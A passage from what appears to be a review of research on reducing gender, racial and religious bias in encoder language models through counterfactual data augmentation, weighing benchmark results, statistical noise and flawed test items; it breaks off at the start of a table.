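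In an invented example, if all the rephrasings form one group with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.11. If they scatter over three groups with a probability of 0.3 each, the entropy is 1.20, and the sentence is a candidate for removal. The researchers score sentences with the same model they want to debias, so the filter keeps sentences that have low entropy under that model.

For BERT, the scores on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs were as follows.

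| Measure | No retraining | Ordinary CDA | Context-CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet stereotype score (50 is parity) | 59.95 | 58.55 | 57.75 |
| StereoSet language modelling score (100 is best) | 79.87 | 68.41 | 78.67 |
| StereoSet combined score, icat (100 is best) | 63.96 | 56.71 | 66.48 |
| CrowS-Pairs stereotype score (50 is parity) | 58.01 | 54.96 | 53.43 |

Ordinary swapping lowered BERT's StereoSet stereotype score by 1.4 points but reduced its language ability by 11.5 points, leaving its combined score worse than before retraining. Context-CDA lowered the stereotype score a little further and kept nearly all of the language ability. The gain in fairness was still small, as the stereotype score moved less than a quarter of the way to parity. The advantage over ordinary swapping also appeared only after 75 to 85 passes through the data. Parihar and colleagues report the same general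 pattern for DistilBERT.

Self-Debias, which adjusts a model's output probabilities during use and leaves its weights unchanged, did better than retraining in Parihar and colleagues' own comparison, with a combined score of 68.47 and a CrowS-Pairs score of 52.29. They argue that such methods are often specific to one model or task, whereas their retraining method worked on all five models they tried. They tested it only with swaps between male and female words, and leave race, religion and non-binary identities to future work.

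## The case that gains are uneven across gender, race and religion

Nearly all the experiments so far targeted gender. When Qian and colleagues also rewrote text for race and age for FairBERTa, the only scores that got worse were on race and age. Other researchers have applied one set of methods to several categories and concluded that success with gender doesn't reliably carry over to other categories.

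The best-known comparison of this kind is the survey by Meade and colleagues, which tested five debiasing methods on gender, race and religion and concluded that they "perform less consistently when mitigating non-gender biases". That conclusion covers all five methods together, so the results for CDA, one of the five, need to be considered separately.

### CDA on BERT, one category at a time

To test CDA, the survey team continued BERT's masked-word training on swapped text from English Wikipedia. They used each word list to train a separate model, one each for gender, race and religion, and scored each model on its own category. The race list has six sets of three terms, which makes it as short as the religion list. Half the sets are place names, such as "Africa, Europe, Asia", and the others are terms like "black, white, asian".

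| Measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is parity) | 57.25 → 56.11 | 62.33 → 56.70 | 62.86 → 60.00 |
| StereoSet (50 is parity) | 60.28 → 59.61 | 57.03 → 56.73 | 59.70 → 58.37 |
| SEAT (0 is best) | 0.620 → 0.722 | 0.620 → 0.569 | 0.492 → 0.339 |

These figures don't match the survey's general conclusion. On CrowS-Pairs and SEAT, race and religion both did better than gender, and on SEAT the gender score got worse. Race did worse than gender only on StereoSet, where religion improved most and race improved least.

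Most of the changes are small, however. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score moved by the equivalent of three of 262 pairs, and the religion score by three of 105. The race score moved by 29 of 516, which is harder to dismiss. The StereoSet changes are all under 1.4 points, but they held up when the team repeated the training with three random seeds. The average scores were 59.45 for gender, 56.72 for race and 58.52 for religion, with standard deviations of 0.16 or less.

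The choice of test items adds more uncertainty than the choice of seed. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) estimated the uncertainty from test items by bootstrapping, or recomputing a score on many random resamples of the data. The margins were ±1.9 points for BERT's StereoSet gender score and ±0.29 for its SEAT score. Every StereoSet and SEAT change in the table is smaller than the corresponding margin, although comparing two models on the same items can be more precise than either score alone.

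The SEAT averages also combine tests on which bias fell with tests on which it rose. Before retraining, BERT's vectors linked pleasant words more strongly with Christian terms than with Muslim terms, with effect sizes of 0.744 and 1.009 on two tests. CDA cut these to 0.355 and 0.424. On the two tests that compare Christian with Jewish terms, the effect sizes moved further from zero, from −0.067 to −0.104 and from −0.147 to −0.474. Negative values mean that pleasant words were linked more strongly with the Jewish terms. The average for religion improved only because the change on the Muslim tests was larger.

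The race average also fell because of just one of seven tests, on which the effect size dropped from 0.887 to 0.418. Results on the other six got slightly worse in total. One of the six gender tests accounts for two thirds of the deterioration in that category.

### The other methods behind the survey's conclusion

Across StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the five methods improved BERT's gender score in nine of ten comparisons, its religion score in eight and its race score in five. Four of the five failures on race came from two methods that edit a model's output vectors without changing its weights.

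Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a simple classifier to predict from a sentence's vector which group's words it contains. It then deletes the directions the classifier used and repeats the process, using 80 classifiers for BERT. SentenceDebias collects pairs of sentences that differ only in a swapped word, finds the directions along which their vectors differ most, and subtracts those directions. Meade and colleagues suggest that both methods do well on the gender SEAT tests because they are designed to remove all information about gender.

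INLP and SentenceDebias, which delete information from a model's vectors, do worse on race than on gender. On CrowS-Pairs, where scores closer to 50 indicate less bias, INLP lowered BERT's gender score from 57.25 to 51.15 but raised its race score from 62.33 to 67.96. SentenceDebias lowered the gender score to 52.29 and left the race score slightly worse, at 62.72. These results are good evidence that such methods work unevenly across categories, but weak evidence about retraining, which works differently.

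Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method overall. It gives the model a sentence such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their religion", identifies which words then become more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output, so it needs no word list. The sentences for gender and race change only the name of the category, so the method's input is about equally good for all three.

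With that input, Self-Debias lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score by 4.96 points for gender, 5.63 for race and 6.67 for religion. It lowered the StereoSet score by 0.94, 2.73 and 2.44 points, respectively. Self-Debias doesn't retrain the model either, but its results suggest that race and religion aren't inherently harder to debias in BERT, and that a method's success may depend on how well its input represents the category.

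### CDA on ALBERT and RoBERTa

The survey's appendix gives the CDA results for two more encoders.

| Model and measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, CrowS-Pairs | 48.09 → 49.24 | 62.52 → 45.44 | 60.00 → 46.67 |
| ALBERT, StereoSet | 59.93 → 55.85 | 57.51 → 53.15 | 60.32 → 58.70 |
| ALBERT, SEAT | 0.623 → 0.953 | 0.552 → 0.534 | 0.431 → 0.309 |
| RoBERTa, CrowS-Pairs | 60.15 → 56.32 | 63.57 → 63.76 | 60.00 → 59.05 |
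| RoBERTa, StereoSet | 66.32 → 64.43 | 61.67 → 60.95 | 64.28 → 64.51 |
| RoBERTa, SEAT | 0.940 → 0.880 | 0.307 → 0.322 | 0.127 → 0.245 |

RoBERTa's results fit the survey's conclusion well. Its gender score improved on all three measures, while race and religion each improved on one, and the gain for religion on CrowS-Pairs amounts to a single sentence pair. On StereoSet, the religion score in the table got slightly worse, but the average over three seeds was slightly better (63.83, standard deviation 0.62), so there is no clear change.

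ALBERT's results look more like BERT's. Bias scores improved on all three measures for race and religion, and on two for gender. On CrowS-Pairs, the retrained ALBERT now prefers the less stereotypical sentence slightly more often than the stereotypical one for race and religion. But its language modelling score also fell by more than ten points in every category, so part of the apparent gain may come from damage to the model.

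Across the three encoders, CDA improved seven of the nine scores for each of gender, race and religion, so by this crude count the gains are even. However, the models that benefit differ from one category to another, and the survey does not explain why. The gains were uneven in GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, where CDA improved none of the three gender scores but two each for race and religion.

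### Repeated runs with adapters, prefixes and prompts

Meade and colleagues repeated their training with different seeds for StereoSet but reported no such results for CrowS-Pairs, where small categories make scores unstable. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained every CDA model five times. They kept the same BERT version, word lists and scoring method.

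Xie and Lukasiewicz also took more care over swaps among three groups. They chose one replacement for each group, applied it throughout the text, and never mapped two groups to the same one. Swapping each word independently could turn both a rabbi and a priest into imams, or change "rabbi" to "imam" and "synagogue" to "church" in the same sentence. For race and religion, they added two consistently swapped versions of each text to the original.

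One set of models had all of BERT's weights retrained, as in the earlier survey. Xie and Lukasiewicz call this "full fine-tuning", though it is continued masked-word training. The other models used cheaper methods that freeze BERT's 110 million weights and train only a small number of added ones. If θ₀ stands for the frozen weights, φ for the added ones and D for the swapped corpus, training looks for

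the φ that minimises masked-word loss(θ₀, φ; D)

Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each layer of BERT, which changes the layer's output H as follows:

H ← H + f(H × W_down) × W_up

H holds 768 numbers for each token. The matrix W_down compresses them to 16, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands them back to 768. Only the two matrices are trainable, and across all layers they add about 304,000 weights, less than 0.3% of the total. Prefix tuning adds 16 trainable vectors to each layer, which every token can use as if they were extra words in the sentence. Prompt tuning adds 16 trainable vectors only to the input.

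The table gives BERT's average stereotype scores over five runs. A dagger marks a statistically significant reduction.

| Category and test | Before | All weights | Prefix | Prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 57.25 | 56.11 | 53.59† | 57.56 | 51.68† |
| Gender, StereoSet | 60.28 | 56.43† | 57.82† | 58.07† | 56.04† |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 62.33 | 57.65† | 57.44† | 58.25† | 57.20† |
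| Race, StereoSet | 57.03 | 57.67 | 56.95 | 58.17 | 59.10 |
| Religion, CrowS-Pairs | 62.86 | 65.33 | 72.76 | 83.05 | 68.00 |
| Religion, StereoSet | 59.70 | 60.76 | 60.61 | 60.07 | 58.93 |

Six of the eight gender bias scores and four of the eight race scores fell significantly, but none of the religion scores did. The race scores improved significantly on CrowS-Pairs under every method, but no method improved them significantly on StereoSet. For religion, all four CrowS-Pairs scores got worse, and after prompt tuning BERT rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 83% of the pairs. Xie and Lukasiewicz conclude that the parameter-efficient methods work for gender and are less effective for race and religion.

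A shortage of trainable weights can't explain the difference. Sixteen added vectors were enough for gender but too few for race and religion, so the researchers tried larger settings. For religion, they settled on 384 vectors in prefix tuning, or about seven million trainable weights, 24 times as many as for gender.

The experiment in the "All weights" column nearly repeats the CDA experiment in the earlier survey by Meade and colleagues, although the length of training and the amount of text differ. The average CrowS-Pairs score for gender is 56.11 in both. For race it is 57.65, against 56.70 in the survey. For religion it is 65.33, against 60.00 in the survey, so measured religious bias fell in the survey but rose in the "All weights" experiment.

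The standard deviation between the five runs was 2.73 points for religion and 3.61 for race. A single run can therefore easily be several points off, so the gain for religion in the earlier survey may have been partly luck. The gain for race looks sounder because it appears in both studies, though only on CrowS-Pairs. The repeated runs, in which religion ranked last, are the best evidence that CDA is uneven on BERT.

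### Possible reasons for the difference

Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the uneven gains to the word lists. The lists for race and religion are much shorter than the one for gender, so they produce less varied text, and they contain more words with several meanings. For example, "black" and "white" are also colours, and a program that swaps "Africa" for "Asia" mostly changes statements about geography.

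Swapping a few religious terms also leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. With this list, "the rabbi read from the Torah at Passover" becomes "the imam read from the Quran at Passover". That sentence is false, and it may be too odd to teach the model much about how people write about Muslims. Changing "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor doesn't cause this problem.

The lists may not fully explain the uneven gains. When Xie and Lukasiewicz used the same lists to retrain GPT-2, its religion score on CrowS-Pairs fell significantly, from 62.86 to 54.86. And FairBERTa's results for race were mixed, even though the perturber avoids many of the errors of a word list.

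The scoring formula may also have affected BERT's religion results. Both teams hide the words that differ between two sentences, so an item about Muslims and Christians compares the probabilities of those two words. If "Christian" is more common in BERT's original training text, that alone would favour the less stereotypical sentence in many pairs and lower the stereotype score. CDA makes the two words about equally common, which would remove this advantage and could raise the score even if no stereotype had grown stronger.

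BERT's scores before retraining are consistent with this idea. Its religion score was 8.6 points higher under the original CrowS-Pairs formula, which is meant to discount word frequency. But Xie and Lukasiewicz didn't score their models both ways, so the idea is untested, and it would not obviously explain a score as high as 83.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Drechsel and Herbold repeated the three-category comparison on BERT in two sizes, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and three next-word models. Their method, GRADIEND, uses the weight changes (gradients) that training would make when the hidden word is, for example, "he" rather than "she" to learn a direction in which to shift the model's weights. They compared it with CDA and several other methods, and found race and religion "substantially harder than gender" to debias. On SEAT, no method produced a statistically significant improvement for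 race or religion.

To summarise the results, they rank the methods on StereoSet and SEAT for each model and average the ranks, where 1 is best.

| Category | No debiasing | CDA |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Race | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Religion | 0.33 | 0.58 |

By this measure, CDA helped with religious bias nearly as much as with gender bias, but didn't help with racial bias. The gain for religion came mostly from SEAT, where CDA's rank was 0.83, against 0.42 for the untreated models. On StereoSet, the ranks were 0.33 and 0.24.

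The ranks are a rough guide. They don't show how large any improvement was, the gender ranking includes combinations of methods that the other two lack, and the averages for CDA leave out the two Llama models. The ranks also differ from Xie and Lukasiewicz's finding about which category benefits least, although that study didn't use SEAT.

Drechsel and Herbold offer a similar explanation for GRADIEND's weaker results on race and religion to the one Xie and Lukasiewicz give for CDA. They built the gender training data carefully, using pronouns whose gender depends only on a preceding name and removing texts in which other words revealed the gender. For race and religion, they selected Wikipedia sentences using a word list, without distinguishing "Christian" the religion from the first name, or "white" as a skin colour from its other uses. The gap between categories may therefore partly reflect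 how much work researchers have put into each, and equally careful data for race and religion might narrow it.

All the encoders in these comparisons date from 2018 or 2019, and work from 2026 still uses them. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports separate scores for gender, race and religion on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT, but doesn't test CDA. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiases BERT and ALBERT for gender and race but not religion. There appears to be no published comparison of CDA across the three categories on ModernBERT or any other encoder of its generation, so it is unknown whether newer models show the same unevenness.

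## The case that a lower score need not mean less bias

Both views so far assume that the scores measure bias, and they differ on how far the scores fall. On a third view, a lower score need not mean less bias. A stereotype score can fall because retraining has damaged the model, because the model has simply had more training, or by chance. Even when the score falls, the test may miss much of the bias. Meade and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They found it hard to say which methods in their survey had worked, because most had worsened the model's language ability and the benchmarks are noisy.

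### Damage that looks like fairness

A model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, so damage to a model can look like a reduction in bias. The score therefore means little unless the model's language ability is also tested.

Meade and colleagues ran two such checks on the BERT they had retrained with gender swaps, and the results conflict. One was pseudo-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts hidden words in ordinary text:

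pseudo-perplexity = exp(−mean of log P(w | the other words)), over every word w

BERT's perplexity, for which lower is better, improved from 4.469 to 4.096, so the probability it typically gave the right word rose from about 22% to 24%. But the test passages and the retraining text both came from Wikipedia, and the researchers suspect that the extra training on Wikipedia explains the improvement. The other check was StereoSet's language modelling score, which fell from 84.17 to 83.08.

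A loss of one point is small, but so are CDA's gains on StereoSet. A rough calculation shows how much of those gains the damage could explain. Suppose the retrained model behaves as before on most items but guesses on a share r of them. Then

new score = (1 − r) × old score + r × 50

for both the language modelling score and the stereotype score. The first gives r, and r then gives the fall in the stereotype score that guessing alone would cause. The table applies this to the survey's averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

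| Model and category | Loss of language modelling score | Fall in stereotype score | Fall expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| BERT, race | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| BERT, religion | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.29 |
| ALBERT, gender | 11.47 | 3.07 | 2.86 |
| ALBERT, race | 12.42 | 4.03 | 2.35 |
| ALBERT, religion | 13.61 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 0.10 | 2.33 | 0.04 |
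| RoBERTa, race | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The objection is very strong for ALBERT, where guessing could account for nearly all the gain on gender and religion and over half the gain on race. It is weaker for BERT, where damage to the model could plausibly explain about a third of the gender gain and a quarter of the religion gain, and it barely applies to RoBERTa.

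These estimates are only rough guides, because a damaged model need not behave as if it were guessing. In tests by Parihar and colleagues, ordinary swapping lowered BERT's language modelling score by 11.5 points. By the same arithmetic, its stereotype score should have dropped by 3.8 points, but it dropped by only 1.4, so a damaged model can evidently keep more of its stereotypes than the calculation implies.

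Tests on ordinary tasks also suggest that the damage to BERT was slight. After fine-tuning on nine standard language tasks, the BERT with gender swaps averaged 77.52, against 77.74 for the original. Without one of those tasks, the average would have risen slightly. The objection is also weak against the pronoun experiment by Sellam and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.4 percentage points.

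### The effect of extra training

Continued training on debiasing data exposes a model to altered text and also trains it for longer. Any further training changes the weights and may change the bias score, so comparing the retrained model with the original can't separate the effect of the altered text from that of the extra training.

Dropout, one of the five methods in the survey by Meade and colleagues, offers a partial check. This standard technique randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one connection. Webster and colleagues had found that raising the dropout rate reduced gender bias, possibly because the interruptions stop a model from learning some associations between words. Meade and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia for the same number of steps as in the CDA experiment, but with more dropout and no swapped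 words. The table shows how each method changed BERT's scores. Negative numbers are improvements, and the StereoSet rows are averages over three seeds.

| Measure and category | Change with CDA | Change with dropout and no swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | −1.14 | −1.91 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | −5.63 | −3.30 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | −2.86 | −7.62 |
| SEAT, gender | +0.102 | +0.144 |
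| SEAT, race | −0.051 | −0.067 |
| SEAT, religion | −0.152 | −0.115 |
| StereoSet, gender | −0.83 | −0.01 |
| StereoSet, race | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| StereoSet, religion | −1.18 | +0.02 |

On CrowS-Pairs, dropout did better than CDA for gender and religion, although it changed no training sentences about either. On SEAT, the two methods had similar effects in all three categories. On the one race test that produced CDA's average improvement, the effect size fell to 0.418 with CDA and 0.417 with dropout. The racial swaps are therefore hard to credit for the improvement, since dropout achieved nearly the same result without them.

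ALBERT's language modelling score fell by more than 12 points with dropout as well, so its loss of language ability probably came from how the team continued the training and not from the swapped words.

Dropout is an imperfect control because it is also a debiasing method. The team raised BERT's dropout rates from the usual 0.10 to 0.20 for the hidden layers and 0.15 for attention, and the higher rates may have reduced bias by themselves. A cleaner control would retrain BERT on the same passages, unswapped, with the usual dropout rates.

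The StereoSet results are better for CDA. It lowered all three of BERT's scores, while dropout hardly changed them. In RoBERTa, CDA lowered the gender score by 2.33 points and dropout lowered it by 0.08. But dropout did better than CDA on race and religion in both RoBERTa and ALBERT, so gender is the only category in which CDA beat dropout in all three encoders, though in ALBERT the difference was within the variation between seeds.

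Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, ran the cleaner control, though on decoder models, which predict the next word and are built differently from BERT. They took three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained each one further on sentences that mention men or women. One copy of each model got the sentences unaltered. Other copies got debiased versions, from which a program had removed strong stereotypes and in which it had swapped some male words for female ones. Some of the swaps followed a simple word list, and others also had to pass checks for grammar and context. The largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had these scores:

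| Test | Original model | Unaltered text | Simple swaps | Checked swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (50 is parity) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| RedditBias (0 is best) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| BBQ, gender questions (0 is best) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST, hurtful completions (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

Training on the debiased text improved on the original model's scores on all four tests, but training on the unaltered text did better still on three of them and almost as well on HONEST. Görge and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain may come from the training itself, and they criticise earlier studies for not including unaltered text as a control. Results for the two smaller models are mixed. On CrowS-Pairs, for example, the debiased text led to a better score than the unaltered text in Llama 3.2 1B and a worse one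 in Qwen3-0.6B.

In the researchers' own occupation test, swapping had an effect that extra training alone did not. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", and the researchers counted the male and female words in the completions. Judging by their scores, about 79% of the original Llama 3.1 8B's gendered words for stereotypically male jobs were male. The share was 80% after training on unaltered text, but after training on checked swaps, male and female words were almost equally common. For stereotypically female jobs, the female share rose slightly, from 71% to 74%. The program had added only female versions of sentences, so training on them moved the model toward female words in general, even for jobs where those words were already more common. All these results concern gender, and encoders may not behave the same way.

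For encoders, the best answer to this objection comes from models trained from scratch, which need no extra training. Sellam and colleagues trained their 25 original BERTs and 25 new ones on swapped text for the same two million steps. The bias correlation was 0.19 for the swapped-text models and 0.42 for the originals. The comparison has a small flaw, because the two groups also differed in how many words per passage were hidden during training. FairBERTa and RoBERTa at 16GB also had equal training, and there too the evidence for the altered text is clearest on gender.

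### Small tests and chance

Most CrowS-Pairs categories have too few sentence pairs to detect a small improvement. In the survey by Meade and colleagues, CDA improved BERT's results by 3 pairs for gender, 3 for religion and about 29 for race. The apparent setback on age for FairBERTa at 16GB, reported by Qian and colleagues, is 11 pairs out of 87.

If different crowdworkers had written the pairs, every score would have come out a little differently. The standard error estimates by how much. For a category with n pairs, in which the model prefers the stereotype in a proportion p,

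standard error = 100 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

BERT's original religion score is 71.4, so its standard error is 100 × √(0.714 × 0.286 ÷ 105), or 4.4 points. Two standard errors on either side give a 95% range of roughly 63 to 80.

Scores vary by chance with the random seed as well as with the choice of test sentences. The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, trained five base-size BERTs that differed only in their seeds. The table shows the standard errors for BERT's original scores alongside the results for these five models.

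| Category | Standard error of BERT's score | Average of five BERTs | Standard deviation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2.2 | 54.4 | 4.7 |
| Gender | 3.0 | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3.7 | 54.9 | 4.5 |
| Nationality | 3.8 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| Religion | 4.4 | 68.9 | 8.0 |
| Age | 5.3 | 55.4 | 4.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 5.1 | 63.2 | 3.4 |
| Physical appearance | 6.1 | 59.1 | 4.9 |
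| Disability | 6.3 | 69.0 | 3.8 |

On many items, three of the five models preferred one sentence and two preferred the other. Yet the models performed about equally well on three ordinary language tasks, so a user could not tell from their accuracy that their bias scores differ. StereoSet scores varied less, by 0.7 points for gender and 2.8 for religion. Some SEAT effect sizes changed sign from one seed to another. Aribandi and colleagues advise researchers to draw conclusions only about the particular model they tested, not about the way it was trained.

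This variation doesn't explain every discrepancy. Google's public BERT scored 62.9 on nationality when Nangia and colleagues tested it, nearly ten standard deviations above the five models' average. Some other difference in training or scoring must have contributed.

The standard errors in the table apply to a single score. They exaggerate the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison on the same sentences, because an oddly worded pair affects both scores in much the same way. McNemar's test is the better choice, since it uses only the pairs on which the model changes its preference. If b pairs change from the stereotype to the alternative and c change in the other direction, then

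McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If retraining had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. When few pairs change, an exact version of the test calculates the probability directly from those even odds.

The published scores give b − c but not the total number of changes, b + c. That is still enough to judge some of the results:

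- The gains on gender and religion can't be significant. Even if only three pairs changed, all in the right direction, three coin tosses come out the same way a quarter of the time.
- The gain on race is significant unless more than about 200 of the 516 pairs changed. So many changes seem unlikely after a short run of continued training.
- The age result for FairBERTa is significant only if the two models disagreed on at most 25 of the 87 pairs. They trained separately from scratch, so they may well have disagreed on more.

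McNemar's test accounts for the choice of sentences but not for the random seed. If RoBERTa's age scores vary between seeds as much as BERT's, the difference between two separately trained models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. FairBERTa's reversal of 12.6 points is about twice that, which is suggestive, but the evidence is weak because this result was picked out from many.

Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both kinds of chance. It randomly samples seeds and test items, each with replacement, calculates the average difference between the two kinds of model, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of samples in which the difference is opposite to the predicted direction. When a study retrains existing models, each draw keeps a model and its retrained version together, much as McNemar's test keeps sentence pairs together.

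Accounting for only one source of chance, the seeds or the occupations, can make a difference look more certain than it is. When the team compared training from scratch on swapped text with continued training, resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, which suggested a clear advantage for training from scratch. Resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132.

A small test can miss a real improvement as easily as it can suggest a false one, so this objection leaves most categories undecided but doesn't show that retraining fails. The gain from CDA on race held up over the five runs by Xie and Lukasiewicz, and the pronoun result over 25. CDA also improved 21 of the 27 scores for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa in the survey. Chance alone would rarely improve so many if the scores were independent, but they aren't, and extra training could have produced some of the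 improvements.

### Faulty test items

More pairs would reduce the noise only if the pairs measured stereotyping. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined random samples from four benchmarks for flaws. The title comes from an item that StereoSet labels as a test of racial stereotypes. The item begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and then offers two sentences about an exchange student.

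| Benchmark | Items with none of the flaws | Items with no flaws beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, missing-word items | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next-sentence items | 0% | 9% |
| WinoBias, two types of sentence | 22% and 38% | 28% and 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include bad spelling, mismatched grammar and pairs that differ in more than one way. The right-hand column shows that correcting them would help little, because most items have deeper problems.

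Some pairs contain no stereotype that could hurt anyone, such as one about whether a Scottish or an American horse would win a race. Others compare groups of different kinds. CrowS-Pairs replaces "poor" with "white" at least 18 times and "Jew" with "white" at least 12 times. In other pairs, only one version makes sense. One pair changes "poor" to "rich" in the sentence "Vince was poor so he had very little money". A model that understands the sentence should prefer the original, so a score nearer 50 on items like this would be a sign of damage to the model.

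Several of the flaws most affect categories other than gender. Writers rarely describe a man as straight, so a pair about "the young gay man" and "the young straight man" partly measures how unusual the second phrase is. A disability item contrasts a construction worker's wheelbarrow with a wheelchair stuck in gravel. A wheelbarrow is more likely than a wheelchair on any building site, regardless of what the model has learned about disabled people.

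The audit was strict, which is one reason not to discard the benchmarks altogether. A single misplaced capital letter could disqualify an item that still contained a recognisable stereotype. Faulty items also stay the same before and after retraining, so many of them will add noise without favouring either result. Blodgett and colleagues themselves worry about discouraging people from testing their models. The strongest result in favour of retraining, the pronoun experiment by Sellam and colleagues, depends least on faulty items because its sentences came from Winogender, which did best in the audit.

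Later researchers have partly acted on the criticism. Qian and colleagues modelled their audit of PANDA on it. Görge and colleagues removed StereoSet items with known conceptual flaws and left out the artificial anti-stereotypes, leaving 237 sentences for testing a stereotype detector. This cleaning makes the remaining items more trustworthy, but the smaller test is noisier.

### Associations that survive debiasing

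Even a well-made test covers only some of the ways a model can encode a stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that debiasing can remove the part that a test measures and leave the rest. They studied static word vectors, for which researchers commonly defined a word's gender bias as its position along a line from "she" to "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One of the two methods they examined sets this quantity to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. The other trains new vectors with a loss that pushes most gender information into a single coordinate, which a user can then delete. Both methods work well when measured by the formula above.

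To look for remaining bias, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most strongly male before debiasing and the 500 that leaned most strongly female. They used a program to sort the debiased vectors into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words with the first method and 85.6% with the second. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

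Debiasing moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications might therefore still learn to mark down a set of words that women tend to use, even if the applications contain no pronouns.

Neither method retrains a model on balanced text, so these results don't apply directly to CDA. The closest evidence comes from Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who balanced the text by swapping names, but a classifier could still recover most words' original leanings.

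Swapping would leave such traces because it changes how often "nurse" appears near "she" but not how often it appears near "receptionist". The two occupations are also similar in ways unrelated to gender, as are "nurse" and "caregiver", so a classifier may partly be detecting types of work. Its success proves that gender leanings remain predictable, but not that a model would use them.

The argument applies most directly to encoders when the training text and the test share a word list, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Other associations may have survived despite their near-perfect scores, much as BERT's bias on first names survived Webster and colleagues' noun and pronoun swaps.

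## Retraining on anti-stereotype sentences: results in nine categories

Word swapping has let researchers compare gender with race, religion and sometimes age. Anti-stereotype sentences don't require a list of words to swap, so they can cover any group with written stereotypes. Zalkikar and Chandra used them to retrain encoders on all nine categories of CrowS-Pairs, in what appears to be the widest comparison of its kind.

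In the version of their paper published at a 2025 computational linguistics conference, Zalkikar and Chandra explain that their aim was to test ways of measuring bias, not to debias models. Retraining gave them models whose bias should have changed in a known direction.

Each of the benchmark's 1,508 sentence pairs has a stereotyped sentence and an anti-stereotype one. One pair has "The poor are really ignorant about how to handle the money they do have" and the same sentence about the rich. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the stereotyped sentences and another on the anti-stereotype sentences. Their tables label the anti-stereotype set "adv", which stands for bias against "advantaged" groups, not for "adversarial".

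They did this with BERT, RoBERTa and two smaller models trained to imitate them, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. In each run they trained on 80% of the sentences for 30 passes and held back 20% to check progress. The loss on the held-back sentences was lowest after the last pass, so the models were still improving on unseen sentences of the same kind.

### Measuring the effect of retraining

To score a sentence, a program hides each word in turn, including the words that differ between the two versions. It compares the model's best guess for the gap with the word that was really there:

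ΔP(word) = log P(best guess) − log P(true word)

ΔP is zero when the model's best guess is correct, and it grows as the true word becomes less likely than the best guess. Suppose the model's best guess is "problems", with a probability of 0.20, and the true word is "money", with a probability of 0.05. ΔP is then log 4, or 1.39. The score for a sentence is the average ΔP over its words.

A second measure, the complementary reciprocal rank (CRR), uses only the position of the true word in the model's list of guesses:

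CRR(word) = 1 − 1 ÷ rank of the true word

When the program hid "money" in the sentence about the poor, the original DistilRoBERTa predicted "problems" and ranked "money" fifth, which gives a CRR of 0.8. In the sentence about the rich, it predicted "wealth" and ranked "money" fourth, for a CRR of 0.75.

Two further versions give more weight to words that receive more attention, which is the model's own weighting of how much each word matters to the others. If a is the average attention on a word, then

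ΔPA(word) = a × ΔP(word)

CRRA(word) = a × (1 + log of the true word's rank)

For all four measures, a lower score means that the model predicts the sentence better. Its preference within a pair is therefore

preference = score of the anti-stereotype sentence − score of the stereotyped sentence

A positive number means that the model predicts the stereotyped version better. The bias score for retraining, or BSRT, compares this preference before and after:

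BSRT = 100 × (pairs in which the preference rose after retraining) ÷ (all pairs)

A BSRT of 50 means that as many pairs moved toward the stereotype as away from it. At zero, every pair moved away.

Zalkikar and Chandra illustrate the calculation with the sentence "he was a black man with a bad temper" and its counterpart about a white man. They apply it to DistilBERT before and after training on the stereotyped half.

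| Measure | "black" version | "white" version | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
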